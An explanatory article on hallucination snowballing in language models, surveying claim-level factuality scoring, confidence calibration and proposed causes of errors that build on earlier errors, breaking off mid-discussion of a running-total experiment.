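# Hallucination Snowballing and the Effect of Preceding Text on Claim Confidence in Long Answers

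## How a language model writes a long answer and how confidence in each claim is measured

Hallucination snowballing is the tendency of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to follow one false statement with others that support it. (A hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no basis.) It is mostly a problem in long answers. A biography a few paragraphs long can contain forty separate statements, some true and some false, and the model uses the earlier ones as input when it writes the later ones. A reader who cannot check all forty would want an estimate of how likely each one is to be true. How far to trust that estimate depends on how the model writes and on what text the model had as input when it produced the estimate.

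An invented example will serve throughout. A user asks for a short biography of a scientist, and the model's answer makes five claims:

1. She was a chemist.
2. She was born in 1901.
3. She won a chemistry prize in 1931.
4. The prize was for work on polymers.
5. She died in 1970.

Claim 1 is false because she was a physicist. Claims 3 and 4 depend on claim 1, since a chemistry prize for polymers would be plausible for a chemist but odd for a physicist. Claims 2 and 5 do not depend on it, because her dates are the same whatever her field.

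### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the question and everything it has written so far as input, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and draws one. That token joins the input and the step repeats. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole answer as a product over the steps:

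p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the question (which the notation omits) and all the tokens before it. A trained model only approximates these probabilities, so each draw introduces some error. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, call the process irrevocable because the model cannot revise a token after drawing it.

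Suppose that after "She was a" the model gives the true word, "physicist", a probability of 0.6 and "chemist" 0.3. It will still write "chemist" in about three runs out of ten, and the probability of every later word will then be conditioned on "chemist". *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes how the model's own output becomes part of the input for its next predictions, and how errors in that output carry forward.

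The model can write a correction ("in fact, she was a physicist"), but the wrong word stays in the text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, correct most errors as they go, and that many other models do not. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5% on the benchmark with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on. Appending the word "Wait" to the model's text with reasoning off raised the score to 79.3%, so the model was already largely able to correct errors but rarely began to do so unprompted.

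A few experimental systems can revise text they have already written. Gat and colleagues' method redraws tokens inside a small window of recent text. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over many passes. Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, trained small models to move a cursor, insert and delete. When these models had just repeated a token by accident, they deleted it with a probability of about 0.86, but they rarely caught plausible substitutes, as "chemist" would be for "physicist".

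### From an answer to a list of checked claims

To measure how much of a long answer is true, researchers first split it into claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Sentences are too coarse for this. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in biographies written by the ChatGPT of that time contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

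Another language model usually does the cutting. Each claim must make sense without its neighbours, so "she" has to become a name. The pipeline in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, asks for self-contained claims of at most 15 words with the pronouns resolved. A checker, human or automatic, then compares each claim with a source such as Wikipedia. Factual precision is the share of claims that the source supports:

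factual precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

If the source supports only the two dates in the example, the factual precision is 2/5, or 40%. A model's FActScore is its average factual precision over the questions it answers.

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the measure: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The second is a problem here. A wrong profession lowers the score no more than a wrong year of death, and the formula ignores the fact that claims 3 and 4 went wrong because of claim 1. It counts three errors, though one might say there was one error with two consequences. The human annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", which for InstructGPT and ChatGPT they used mostly for facts that depended on an earlier unsupported fact. Such facts made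 up as much as 14% of InstructGPT's output and counted against its score. The measure also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its precision by writing less.

The scores of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for the search-assisted PerplexityAI are now dated, but the method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps the same two steps and assumptions in an open-source version.

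Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so automatic checkers have mostly replaced it. Min and colleagues' automatic checker came within 2% of the human score for a whole model, but an average can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. Individual labels matter in confidence research because a true claim wrongly labeled false looks like overconfidence if the model gave it a high confidence score. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 check 100 biography claims by another model, DeepSeek Flash, against Wikipedia. It marked 20 claims as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those labels after reading all 20.

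### Four ways to get a confidence score

Four kinds of score are commonly used. They differ in how much computation and what access to the model they need. They also differ in whether the model has the preceding text (everything it wrote before the claim) in its context when it produces the score, which determines whether the score measures confidence in the claim given that text or in the claim alone.

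A language model computes a probability for each token as it writes. The simplest confidence score for a claim multiplies or averages the probabilities of its tokens. Each probability is conditioned on the earlier tokens, so the score always depends on the preceding text. Providers of closed models often do not release these probabilities.

Raw probabilities also combine different kinds of uncertainty. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) separates uncertainty about which claim to make next, about how to word it, and about the fact itself. Only the last bears on whether the claim is true. Its method, claim-conditioned probability, takes the likeliest alternatives to each word and uses a second model to sort them into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that change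 the subject. It then divides the probability of the first group by the combined probability of the first two. Suppose that after "She won a chemistry prize in" the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.4, "1934" 0.1 and "Berlin" 0.5. "Berlin" would begin a different claim, so it is excluded, and the score for "1931" is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8, compared with a raw probability of 0.4. This score still measures confidence in the year on the assumption that she won a chemistry prize.

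To measure **P(True)**, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and took the probability of "(A)" as the score. For long answers, researchers ask the same question about each claim in turn. The prompt may or may not include the preceding text. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) uses one version with the claim alone and another that adds context. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can instead ask the question repeatedly and count the answers, as *SeSE* (2025) does with ten repetitions per claim.

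Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples tend to lie close to the border of what it would accept as true. They add that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from a third party's.

One way to measure confidence is to have the model state it as a number, such as a percentage or a score from 0 to 10. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried asking for the number together with the answer and asking for it in a second turn of the same conversation. Both ways leave the answer in context, and removing it would require sending the claim by itself in a new session. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained models to write a score after every sentence, either while composing the answer or while going through a finished text. In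 both settings, each score follows all the earlier sentences and scores.

Any model that can write can state its confidence as a number, but that number changes with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The scores shifted by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

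**Sampling agreement** is measured by having the model answer the same question several more times and taking the share of new answers that support the claim. If 14 of 20 new biographies say that she won a chemistry prize in 1931, claim 3 gets a score of 0.7. The original answer's preceding text is not in context when the model writes these biographies. But each new biography has its own preceding text, and if most of them also open with "chemist", their later sentences follow from the same mistake.

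Rewinding the original answer to just before a claim and regenerating the next sentence keeps the preceding text, but it measures confidence badly because the new sentences can differ without disagreeing. One may be about a person's family and the next about her profession, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They instead turned each claim into questions that it would answer ("When did she win the prize?"), sampled new answers, and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. Sampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In Meyer and colleagues' test on short trivia questions, all three new answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

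### Calibration and AUROC

One way to judge a confidence score is by its calibration. A score is calibrated if, at every confidence level, the share of claims that are true matches the confidence, so that 80% of claims with a confidence of 0.8 are true. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. To compute it, one sorts the claims into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it.

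Confidence scores should also separate true claims from false ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every true claim scores higher than every false one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

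Take the five claims again, with only the dates true, and two invented scores:

| Claim | True? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemist | no | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 2. Born in 1901 | yes | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 3. Chemistry prize in 1931 | no | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 4. Work on polymers | no | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 5. Died in 1970 | yes | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.55 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the claims are true, but it cannot help find the false ones. Score B ranks both true claims above all three false ones but is poorly calibrated. With bins a tenth wide, all its values fall into the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.95 and only 40% of the claims are true. Checking the most doubtful claims first requires a high AUROC, and accepting every claim above 0.9 requires good calibration as well.

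In real tests, the score that better separates right answers from wrong ones can also be the less well calibrated. On 99 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found that DeepSeek Flash's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones much better than sampling agreement did (AUROC 0.92 against 0.77). But P(True) had twice the calibration error (0.13 against 0.06) because it was too low, averaging 0.78 when 91% of the answers were right. The model's stated confidence had a better AUROC and a lower calibration error than either. On long answers from an older and smaller model, Llama 3 8B, *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* found that sampling agreement had a better AUROC than a stated rating from 0 to 10 on one set of questions (0.77 against 0.67), but a worse ECE (0.085 against 0.035).

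The two studies therefore disagree about whether sampling agreement ranks claims well, probably in part because they drew different numbers of samples. Meyer and colleagues drew three, which allows only four scores, so many claims tie, while the older study drew 20. The studies also differ in their models and the length of the answers, and the trivia result is based on fewer than ten errors per model.

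There is less evidence on long answers from current models. In the 100 biography claims by DeepSeek Flash, stated confidence averaged 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, with an AUROC of 0.88. Only five claims were contradicted, and one of those had a confidence of at least 0.9. The model wrote and scored five claims about each person in a single response, so the other four claims were already in its context when it scored the fifth.

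## False claims that a model makes to support an earlier mistake

A snowballed error is a false claim that follows from or supports an earlier mistake, and that the same model rejects when asked about it separately. In the invented biography, the model called a physicist a chemist and then gave her a chemistry prize in 1931. Suppose a user asks in a new session, "Did she win a chemistry prize in 1931?" If the model answers no, the prize was a snowballed error. If it answers yes, the prize was an error of ignorance, because the model gets the fact wrong even without "chemist" in its context. Calling her a chemist was not a snowballed error, because no mistake came before it. A wrong year of death would not be one either, even if the model rejected it separately, because the year does not depend on her field.

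The two types of error need different remedies. A model that lacks a fact needs a source, such as a search engine, but one that writes something it would reject could in principle catch the error without outside help.

### Three sets of yes/no questions

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) coined the term "hallucination snowballing" and ran the main experiment on it in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They expected snowballing on questions that meet two conditions. The first is early commitment, where the model states its answer before explaining it, as people usually do with yes/no questions. To be coherent, the explanation then has to agree with that answer.

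The other condition is that the question takes too many successive steps for the model to answer with its first token, since a model does a limited amount of computation before each token. For example, testing whether a number just under 10,000 is prime by trial division can take 25 divisions, one for each prime below 100. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal which implies that transformers, the type of network behind these models, cannot solve such problems in a single step unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false. The theorem applies only to inputs above some size, so it does not show whether testing five-digit numbers is too hard for a single step.

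They wrote three sets of 500 questions, and the right answer is the same throughout each set:

- The prime questions ask whether a number is prime. All the numbers are primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always yes, and a model that says no has to come up with factors.
- The senator questions ask whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer is always no, and a model that says yes has to name someone.
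- The flight questions list 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and ask whether a traveller can get from one city to another. The right answer is always no, and a model that says yes has to describe a route, which must include a flight that does not exist or two flights that do not connect.

In the best-known example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. The answer "not prime" was the first mistake, and the factorisation was the snowballed error.

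The researchers repeated this check for every wrong answer, asking the same model in a new session about the factors, the senator's name or the faulty flight it had given. If the model made the same claim again, they did not count it as a snowballed error. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. It repeated this in the new session, so by their definition it was an error of ignorance.

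### How often the models rejected their own claims

The models committed to an answer early. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of cases and GPT-3.5's in 98.40%. They were usually wrong, and they then justified every wrong answer. In the table, "346 of 374" means that the model got 374 of the 500 questions wrong and rejected its own supporting claim in 346 of those cases. The last two columns average the three sets.

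| Model | Primes | Senators | Flights | Error rate | Share of errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 346 of 374 | 323 of 435 | 417 of 442 | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | 125 of 339 | 98 of 153 | 396 of 410 | 60.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 215 of 248 | 257 of 265 | 474 of 487 | 66.7% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 478 of 494 | 237 of 263 | 356 of 381 | 75.9% | 93.4% |
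| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 470 of 473 | 363 of 371 or 471 | 464 of 485 | 88.6% | 90.7% |

The paper has two slips in its senator figures for GPT-3.5. It gives 98 of 153 as 68.6% instead of 64%. It also gives the number of errors in the 2024 rerun as 371 in one place and 471 in another, so GPT-3.5 rejected either 98% of them (if 371 is right) or 77% (if 471 is right). Neither changes the overall result.

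OpenAI had updated both models by March 2024. GPT-4 then made somewhat fewer errors than before and GPT-3.5 made many more, but both still rejected most of the claims they had made to support their errors.

These percentages are weak evidence about biographies. A prime has no factors other than 1 and itself, so once GPT-4 had written that 9677 was not prime, any factorisation it added had to be false. It could avoid a second false claim only by stopping or by retracting the first, and Zhang and colleagues saw it retract in a few cases. By contrast, a biography that opens with the wrong profession can still give the right birthplace. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues suggested that one mistake also leads to others in open-ended text, but they did not test this. Testing it requires comparing what a model writes after a true opening with what it writes after a false one,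 as some later experiments do.

### Step-by-step prompts and other ways of choosing words

If early commitment causes the errors, having the model reason first should reduce them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding "Let's think step by step" to each of 1,500 questions. GPT-4's errors fell from 1,251 to 58, and GPT-3.5's fell from 902 to 141. With the added prompt, neither model made any errors on the senator questions. Llama-2-70B did not improve overall, making 1,000 errors before and 1,003 after. It made more errors on the prime number questions and fewer on the other two sets.

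Most of the remaining errors were still snowballed. GPT-4 rejected its supporting claims in 55 of its 58 errors. In one flight question, GPT-3.5 wrote partway through its reasoning that there were three flights out of city E, when there were only two. It then listed a third, to city C, and used it in the route. In a new session, it answered that this flight did not exist. A wrong count in the middle of an answer can therefore have the same effect as a wrong yes or no at the start.

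The prompt also worked much less well on composite questions, which combine three problems in one. An example is "Are any of the following numbers not prime: 2171, 2843, 1289?" GPT-4 got 57% of these wrong and GPT-3.5 60%, even with the step-by-step prompt. On average across the three sets, they rejected 78% and 67% of their supporting claims. Zhang and colleagues read through the outputs and found that the models were again committing to answers too early. (The example has a problem of its own. The numbers are all supposed to be prime, but 2171 is 13 × 167.)

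Changing how the model picks tokens made little difference. The main experiment used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature gives less likely tokens a better chance, so the model might sometimes start with the right answer. At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-4's error rate fell only from 83.4% to 81.7%, and the share of errors it rejected fell from 87.0% to 84.9%.

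Beam search keeps several partial answers and ends with the most probable one overall, so it can drop an answer that starts badly in favor of a better one. The researchers could try it only on Llama-2-70B, with ten partial answers. Errors on primes fell from 248 to 176, but errors on senators rose from 265 to 365. With a small improvement on flights, the total number of errors stayed at exactly 1,000.

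A model that starts with a wrong answer does not always make false claims to support it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reused the 500 primes with a step-by-step prompt. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards. Asked whether 17077 is prime, it wrote "No", then worked through the steps correctly and concluded that the number was prime, without inventing a factor to support its first answer.

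### Does rejecting a claim show that the model knew it was false?

In their paper, Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-4 "appears to know" that 13 is not a factor of 9677. In a presentation of the work, they go further, saying the high rejection rates show that the models have the necessary knowledge. There are two main reasons to doubt this conclusion.

The correct answer to every check is "no". The proposed factors do not divide the primes, none of the named senators both represented the state and attended the college, and the flights do not exist or do not connect. A model that always answered "no" would therefore pass every check, even if it could not tell true claims from false ones. A fair test would also check true claims, with questions such as "Is 9685 divisible by 13?", and count how often the model wrongly rejects them, but the experiment had no such control.

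A leaning towards "No" is a serious problem for the questions about primes, because the first wrong answer there is also "No". A model that leans strongly towards "No" would say that 9677 is not prime and then that 13 does not divide it, exactly as a model that snowballs would.

Models of that period did tend to favour one answer, whatever the number. Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes and found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite. The March version of GPT-3.5 did much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested composites with no factor below 30, so that a model could not spot them from the last digit. They concluded that the March and June versions of both models were mostly guessing. GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 moved in the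 opposite direction. Both groups used step-by-step prompts. Zhang and colleagues asked the plain question, and their GPT-4, probably the March version, called 75% of the primes composite. The preferred answer therefore seems to depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model.

The March 2024 rerun fits this explanation too. Between the two runs, the share of primes that GPT-3.5 called composite rose from 68% to 95%, and the share of its own proposed factors that it rejected rose from 37% to 99%. A stronger tendency to answer "No" would explain both changes, although the model may instead have got much better at division and worse at recognising primes.

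Newer models also tend to favor one answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o, questions about legal texts. When he turned a neutral choice between two options into an English yes/no question, all five chose the "no" option more often. Most still favored "no" when he asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant the opposite. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on simple inferences about what is probable or possible. Most consistently preferred one answer, which was "yes" for some models and "no" for others. Hasan and colleagues scored each model on the questions where "yes" was right or those where "no" was right, whichever it did worse on. Only nine models beat chance on this measure.

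A tendency to answer "No" cannot explain the senator and flight results as easily, because the wrong first answer there is "Yes" and a model that always said "No" would have made no errors. With the prime questions excluded, GPT-4 still rejected 84% of its supporting claims, GPT-3.5 88% and Llama-2-70B 97%. The composite prime questions are also weak evidence against this explanation, because they ask whether any of the numbers is *not* prime, which makes "No" the right answer. GPT-4 got 352 of the 500 wrong and rejected its supporting claims in 279 of those cases. A tendency to say "No" would have made it right more often, though a tendency to call numbers composite could still have contributed.

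Even on the senator and flight questions, a model may reject a claim without knowing that it is false. It might lean towards "yes" on "Was there ever a senator who …?" and towards "no" on a question about one named person. Hasan and colleagues found that rewording a question could change a model's answers. Only a control with true claims would show how many of the rejections reflect knowledge.

The senator questions provide other evidence that the models had the right information. In answer to the question about the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 offered John P. Hale, a senator from New Hampshire. It named Bowdoin College as his college but added that he later attended law school at Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked separately whether Pennsylvania was his alma mater, GPT-4 answered no and named Bowdoin again. A bias towards answering "No" would not explain how it named the right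 college. However, the follow-up question did not cover the law school, so it did not quite test the false claim.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, looked for the source of such errors in training data. They examined 500 cases in which Llama and OLMo models named the wrong college for a senator. Meta has not published Llama's training data, so for the Llama models they searched a large web corpus instead, and they commonly found the correct college there. These errors do not look like simple gaps in the data, although a model can fail to learn a fact that its training data contains.

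The other reason for doubt is that the check is easier than the original question. To answer "Is 9677 prime?" a model has to rule out every possible factor, while the check takes one division. The senator question requires a search through everyone who ever represented a state, but the check is about one named person. The flight question requires tracing routes, and its check mostly requires finding a line in a list in the prompt. A model that passes the check may therefore have been unable to answer the original question in one step. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' account, in which the first mistake comes from a lack of computation and only the second is snowballed.

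The finding that models write claims they reject elsewhere also holds even though the check is easier, but the difference in difficulty weakens the idea that the model "knew" the claim was false while writing it. The check asks the model to judge one specific candidate, which nothing in the original answer did. Greedy decoding also outputs only the likelier answer, so a model that gives "No" a probability of 0.55 rejects the claim just as one that gives it 0.99 does. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of how confident the model was.

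### Replications and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a full replication on models from 2025 or 2026, or on any model that reasons before it answers. The closest is a benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues, which includes the same three sets of questions and was run on 14 models, the newest being GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. The prompts told the model to begin with yes or no, which forced it to commit early. On average, 86% of the checkable statements in GPT-4 Turbo's answers were false. Llama-3-70B, at 87%, did slightly worse than Llama-2-70B, at 84%. These results confirm the high error rates, but the researchers did not ask the models about their claims in a new session, so the results cannot show how many of the errors were snowballed.

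Other papers use the same questions or the same word for something else. *SCE* (2025) reuses the prime and senator questions, but with wrong answers that the researchers wrote, such as "No, it is not a prime number." *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) uses "snowball errors" for errors that add up over a model's reasoning steps, whether or not the model would reject each one on its own.

Reasoning models do not state their answer first, which removes the first of the two conditions. They would very likely do well on the original questions, as GPT-4 did with the step-by-step prompt. A replication would therefore need harder questions, though they might not have to be much harder. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 failed to determine whether the brackets in a short string were balanced.

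Reasoning before answering also does not guarantee that the answer comes from the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes cases in which a model's answer is fixed before the model writes its reasoning, even though the answer appears last.

There are signs that reasoning models sometimes build on their own mistakes. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" while reasoning about a date, and 2005 was wrong. The paper also found that the model made up details that supported its first guess. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found wrong answers in which a model kept repeating the same false sentence. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025)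 reports that later steps in a small DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning tended to draw on earlier false steps, which made the earlier errors hard to correct.

All of this fits snowballing, but it would also fit a model that didn't know the right answer. A model that wrongly believes the answer is 2005 would also invent details to support it, and would defend them in a new session. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a review from October 2026, still lists the reuse of errors as a hypothesis. It also notes that longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to make errors and to correct them.

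*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test to use the word "snowballing", tested 11 models on 2,000 six-turn conversations about pictures. In the third turn, the user asks about something that is not in the picture, and the next two questions build on it. In the sixth, the user tells the model to look at the image again. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 62% of the questions correctly in the first turn, 11% in the fifth and 74% in the sixth. GPT-5 went from 68% to 49% and then 78%, while Kimi K2.5 did as well in the fifth turn as in the first (65%). Jiang and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the models still had the visual information but let the conversation override it. However, each turn asks a different question, so some of the rise and fall may come from differences in difficulty. GPT-5's accuracy had already dropped to 39% in the second turn, before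 the user introduced the main false premise. Because that premise comes from the user, the test measures whether a model goes along with someone else's mistake rather than its own.

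## Why a mistake already in the text makes further mistakes more likely

One false claim in an answer could lead to more for at least four possible reasons. Several may operate at once, but they affect different claims. In the invented biography, some predict only the false chemistry prize, which depends on the wrong profession, while others predict that even the year of death becomes less reliable.

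### Consistency with earlier sentences

Published text is mostly consistent, because an author who gets someone's profession wrong usually fixes it before publication. A model trained on such text therefore has few examples of a statement followed by its retraction. After mistakenly writing "She was a chemist", the model is more likely to say she won a chemistry prize than to write "in fact, she was a physicist".

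This explanation predicts false claims that agree with the first mistake, such as claims 3 and 4, but it doesn't explain why the dates would be wrong. It fits Zhang and colleagues' yes/no questions, where the false factors and senators all supported the first wrong answer. It would also explain why appending "Wait" made Qwen3-32B correct many more errors in *Self-Correction Bench*, since a retraction naturally follows "Wait".

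### Exposure bias

In basic training, a model predicts each token of a human-written text from the tokens before it. When it writes an answer, the earlier tokens are its own and may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model that has never practised continuing from its own mistakes may do so badly.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on German-to-English translation programs. They trained the programs on medical text and then tried them on other material, such as laws and film subtitles. On the unfamiliar material, 33% to 35% of the translations were fluent but unrelated to the original, compared with 1% to 2% on medical text. For instance, "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") became "Do not pass it".

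The researchers then trained the programs further on their own translations, rewarding those close to a human one. This reduced the share of unrelated translations from 35% to 29% in one version of the program and from 33% to 26% in another, so exposure bias seems to have caused some of them but not most.

Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that the program gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences. These were about the same after the first few words, so a translation that started wrongly was penalized little for its later words. Researchers already disagreed about how much earlier errors matter in general. According to Wang and Sennrich, Wu and colleagues had argued in 2018 that the literature overstated their role.

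Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, worked out how fast errors could build up. Let ε be the average error per step when the preceding text is human-written, and T the number of steps. The total error R when the model continues from its own text then lies between two bounds:

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

At the lower bound, mistakes do not cause other mistakes. The upper bound covers the worst case, where a single mistake can spoil every later step. With an error of 0.01 per step and 50 steps, the total error is between 0.5 and 25.

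They measured this on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, which continued Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. They describe the growth as near-quadratic, meaning that total error rose almost with the square of the length. But the total stayed close to the lower bound, at 39% above it with ordinary sampling and 61% above it with greedy decoding. At 512 tokens, the upper bound is 512 times the lower one. "Error" here means the distance between GPT-2's probabilities and those of a version trained further on Wikipedia, which stood in for a human author. It covers repetition and odd wording as well as false claims.

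If exposure bias is the cause, a mistake should do more harm the stranger it makes the text. A garbled or repetitive passage should lead to errors of every kind, including wrong dates. A false but ordinary sentence, such as "She was a chemist", should do little harm in this way. Training a model on its own output should also reduce the problem, and current models get a great deal of such training through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and is rewarded for good ones. Exposure bias is therefore probably a smaller part of the explanation now than it was for GPT-2.

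### Treating a choice as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an explanation that depends on the difference between observing something and doing it, and that would apply even to a model that predicts text perfectly.

"Shaking the Foundations" gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, in which the opened box always contains the prize. The model then has to choose without being told where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. Given that box 1 was opened, it calculates a probability of 1 that the prize is inside. The correct probability is 1/2, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

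The calculation goes wrong because of a confounder, a hidden variable that affects both the choice and the outcome. Here the confounder is the prize's location, which determined the expert's choice but did not affect the model's. Causal inference marks this distinction with the do-operator. In the example, P(prize | box 1), the probability after observing the expert open box 1, is 1. P(prize | do(box 1)), the probability after opening the box oneself, is 1/2.

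In the biography, the hidden variable is the scientist's real field. Human biographers usually know it, so in training text the word "chemist" is good evidence that someone was a chemist. When a model guesses "chemist", the word is not evidence of the person's field, but next-token prediction conditions on it just as it would if a biographer had written it.

Suppose, as before, that the model gives "physicist" a probability of 0.6 and "chemist" 0.3. Suppose also that half of all chemists like her won a chemistry prize, that nobody else did, and that biographers never get the field wrong. Then:

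P(prize | "chemist") = 0.5

P(prize | do("chemist")) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

A model that treats a word it generated as if a biographer had written it will assign a probability of 0.5, more than three times the correct value. Opening a box would reveal the frog, but writing a biography gives the model no such feedback unless it looks something up.

Like consistency, this explanation puts only the related claims at risk, but it makes three further predictions:

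- The model's confidence that she was a chemist should rise once it has written the word. Consistency requires only that the later text agrees.
- The effect should disappear when the hidden fact is in the prompt. Ortega and colleagues show that observing and doing give the same probabilities once the confounder is known. If the user pastes in an article that calls her a physicist, a slip should not lead to a chemistry prize.
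- Prior knowledge should protect the model, because real biographers make mistakes. Say that they write "chemist" for 95% of chemists and 5% of other people. A model that starts with a probability of 0.3 that she was a chemist would go up to 0.89 after the word, but one that starts at 0.01 would reach only 0.16.

The paper's argument is a derivation, and its example of a chatbot misled by its own words is an imagined conversation about a fast-food menu. The derivation shows what effect conditioning on a model's own earlier output would have, but not how much of the error in real answers comes from it.

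### Imitating a careless author

Some authors make more mistakes than others. A text that already contains several errors probably comes from a careless author, so it is likely to contain more. A model that has learned this pattern would continue a text containing errors with further errors.

If the model treats a mistake as a sign of a careless author, unrelated claims should also become less reliable. A wrong profession would make an error in the year of death more likely, and the risk should grow with the share of earlier claims that are wrong. But this requires the model to register in some way that those claims are wrong. If its training gives it no reason to doubt that the person was a chemist, the mistake does not suggest a careless author. Under the evidence explanation, by contrast, the mistake causes further errors because the model accepts it as true.

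### Running totals with planted errors

Researchers use the term self-conditioning for when a model makes more mistakes because its context contains its own earlier ones. The main experiment on it, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), used a task that needs no outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user sends one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

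The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake did not automatically count as two. For example, if a model had written 90 instead of 88 and the next step was to subtract 31, then 59 would count as correct.

Of seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested with no reasoning allowed, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. But accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

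The drop in accuracy could have come from the longer context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, which they attribute to length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose.

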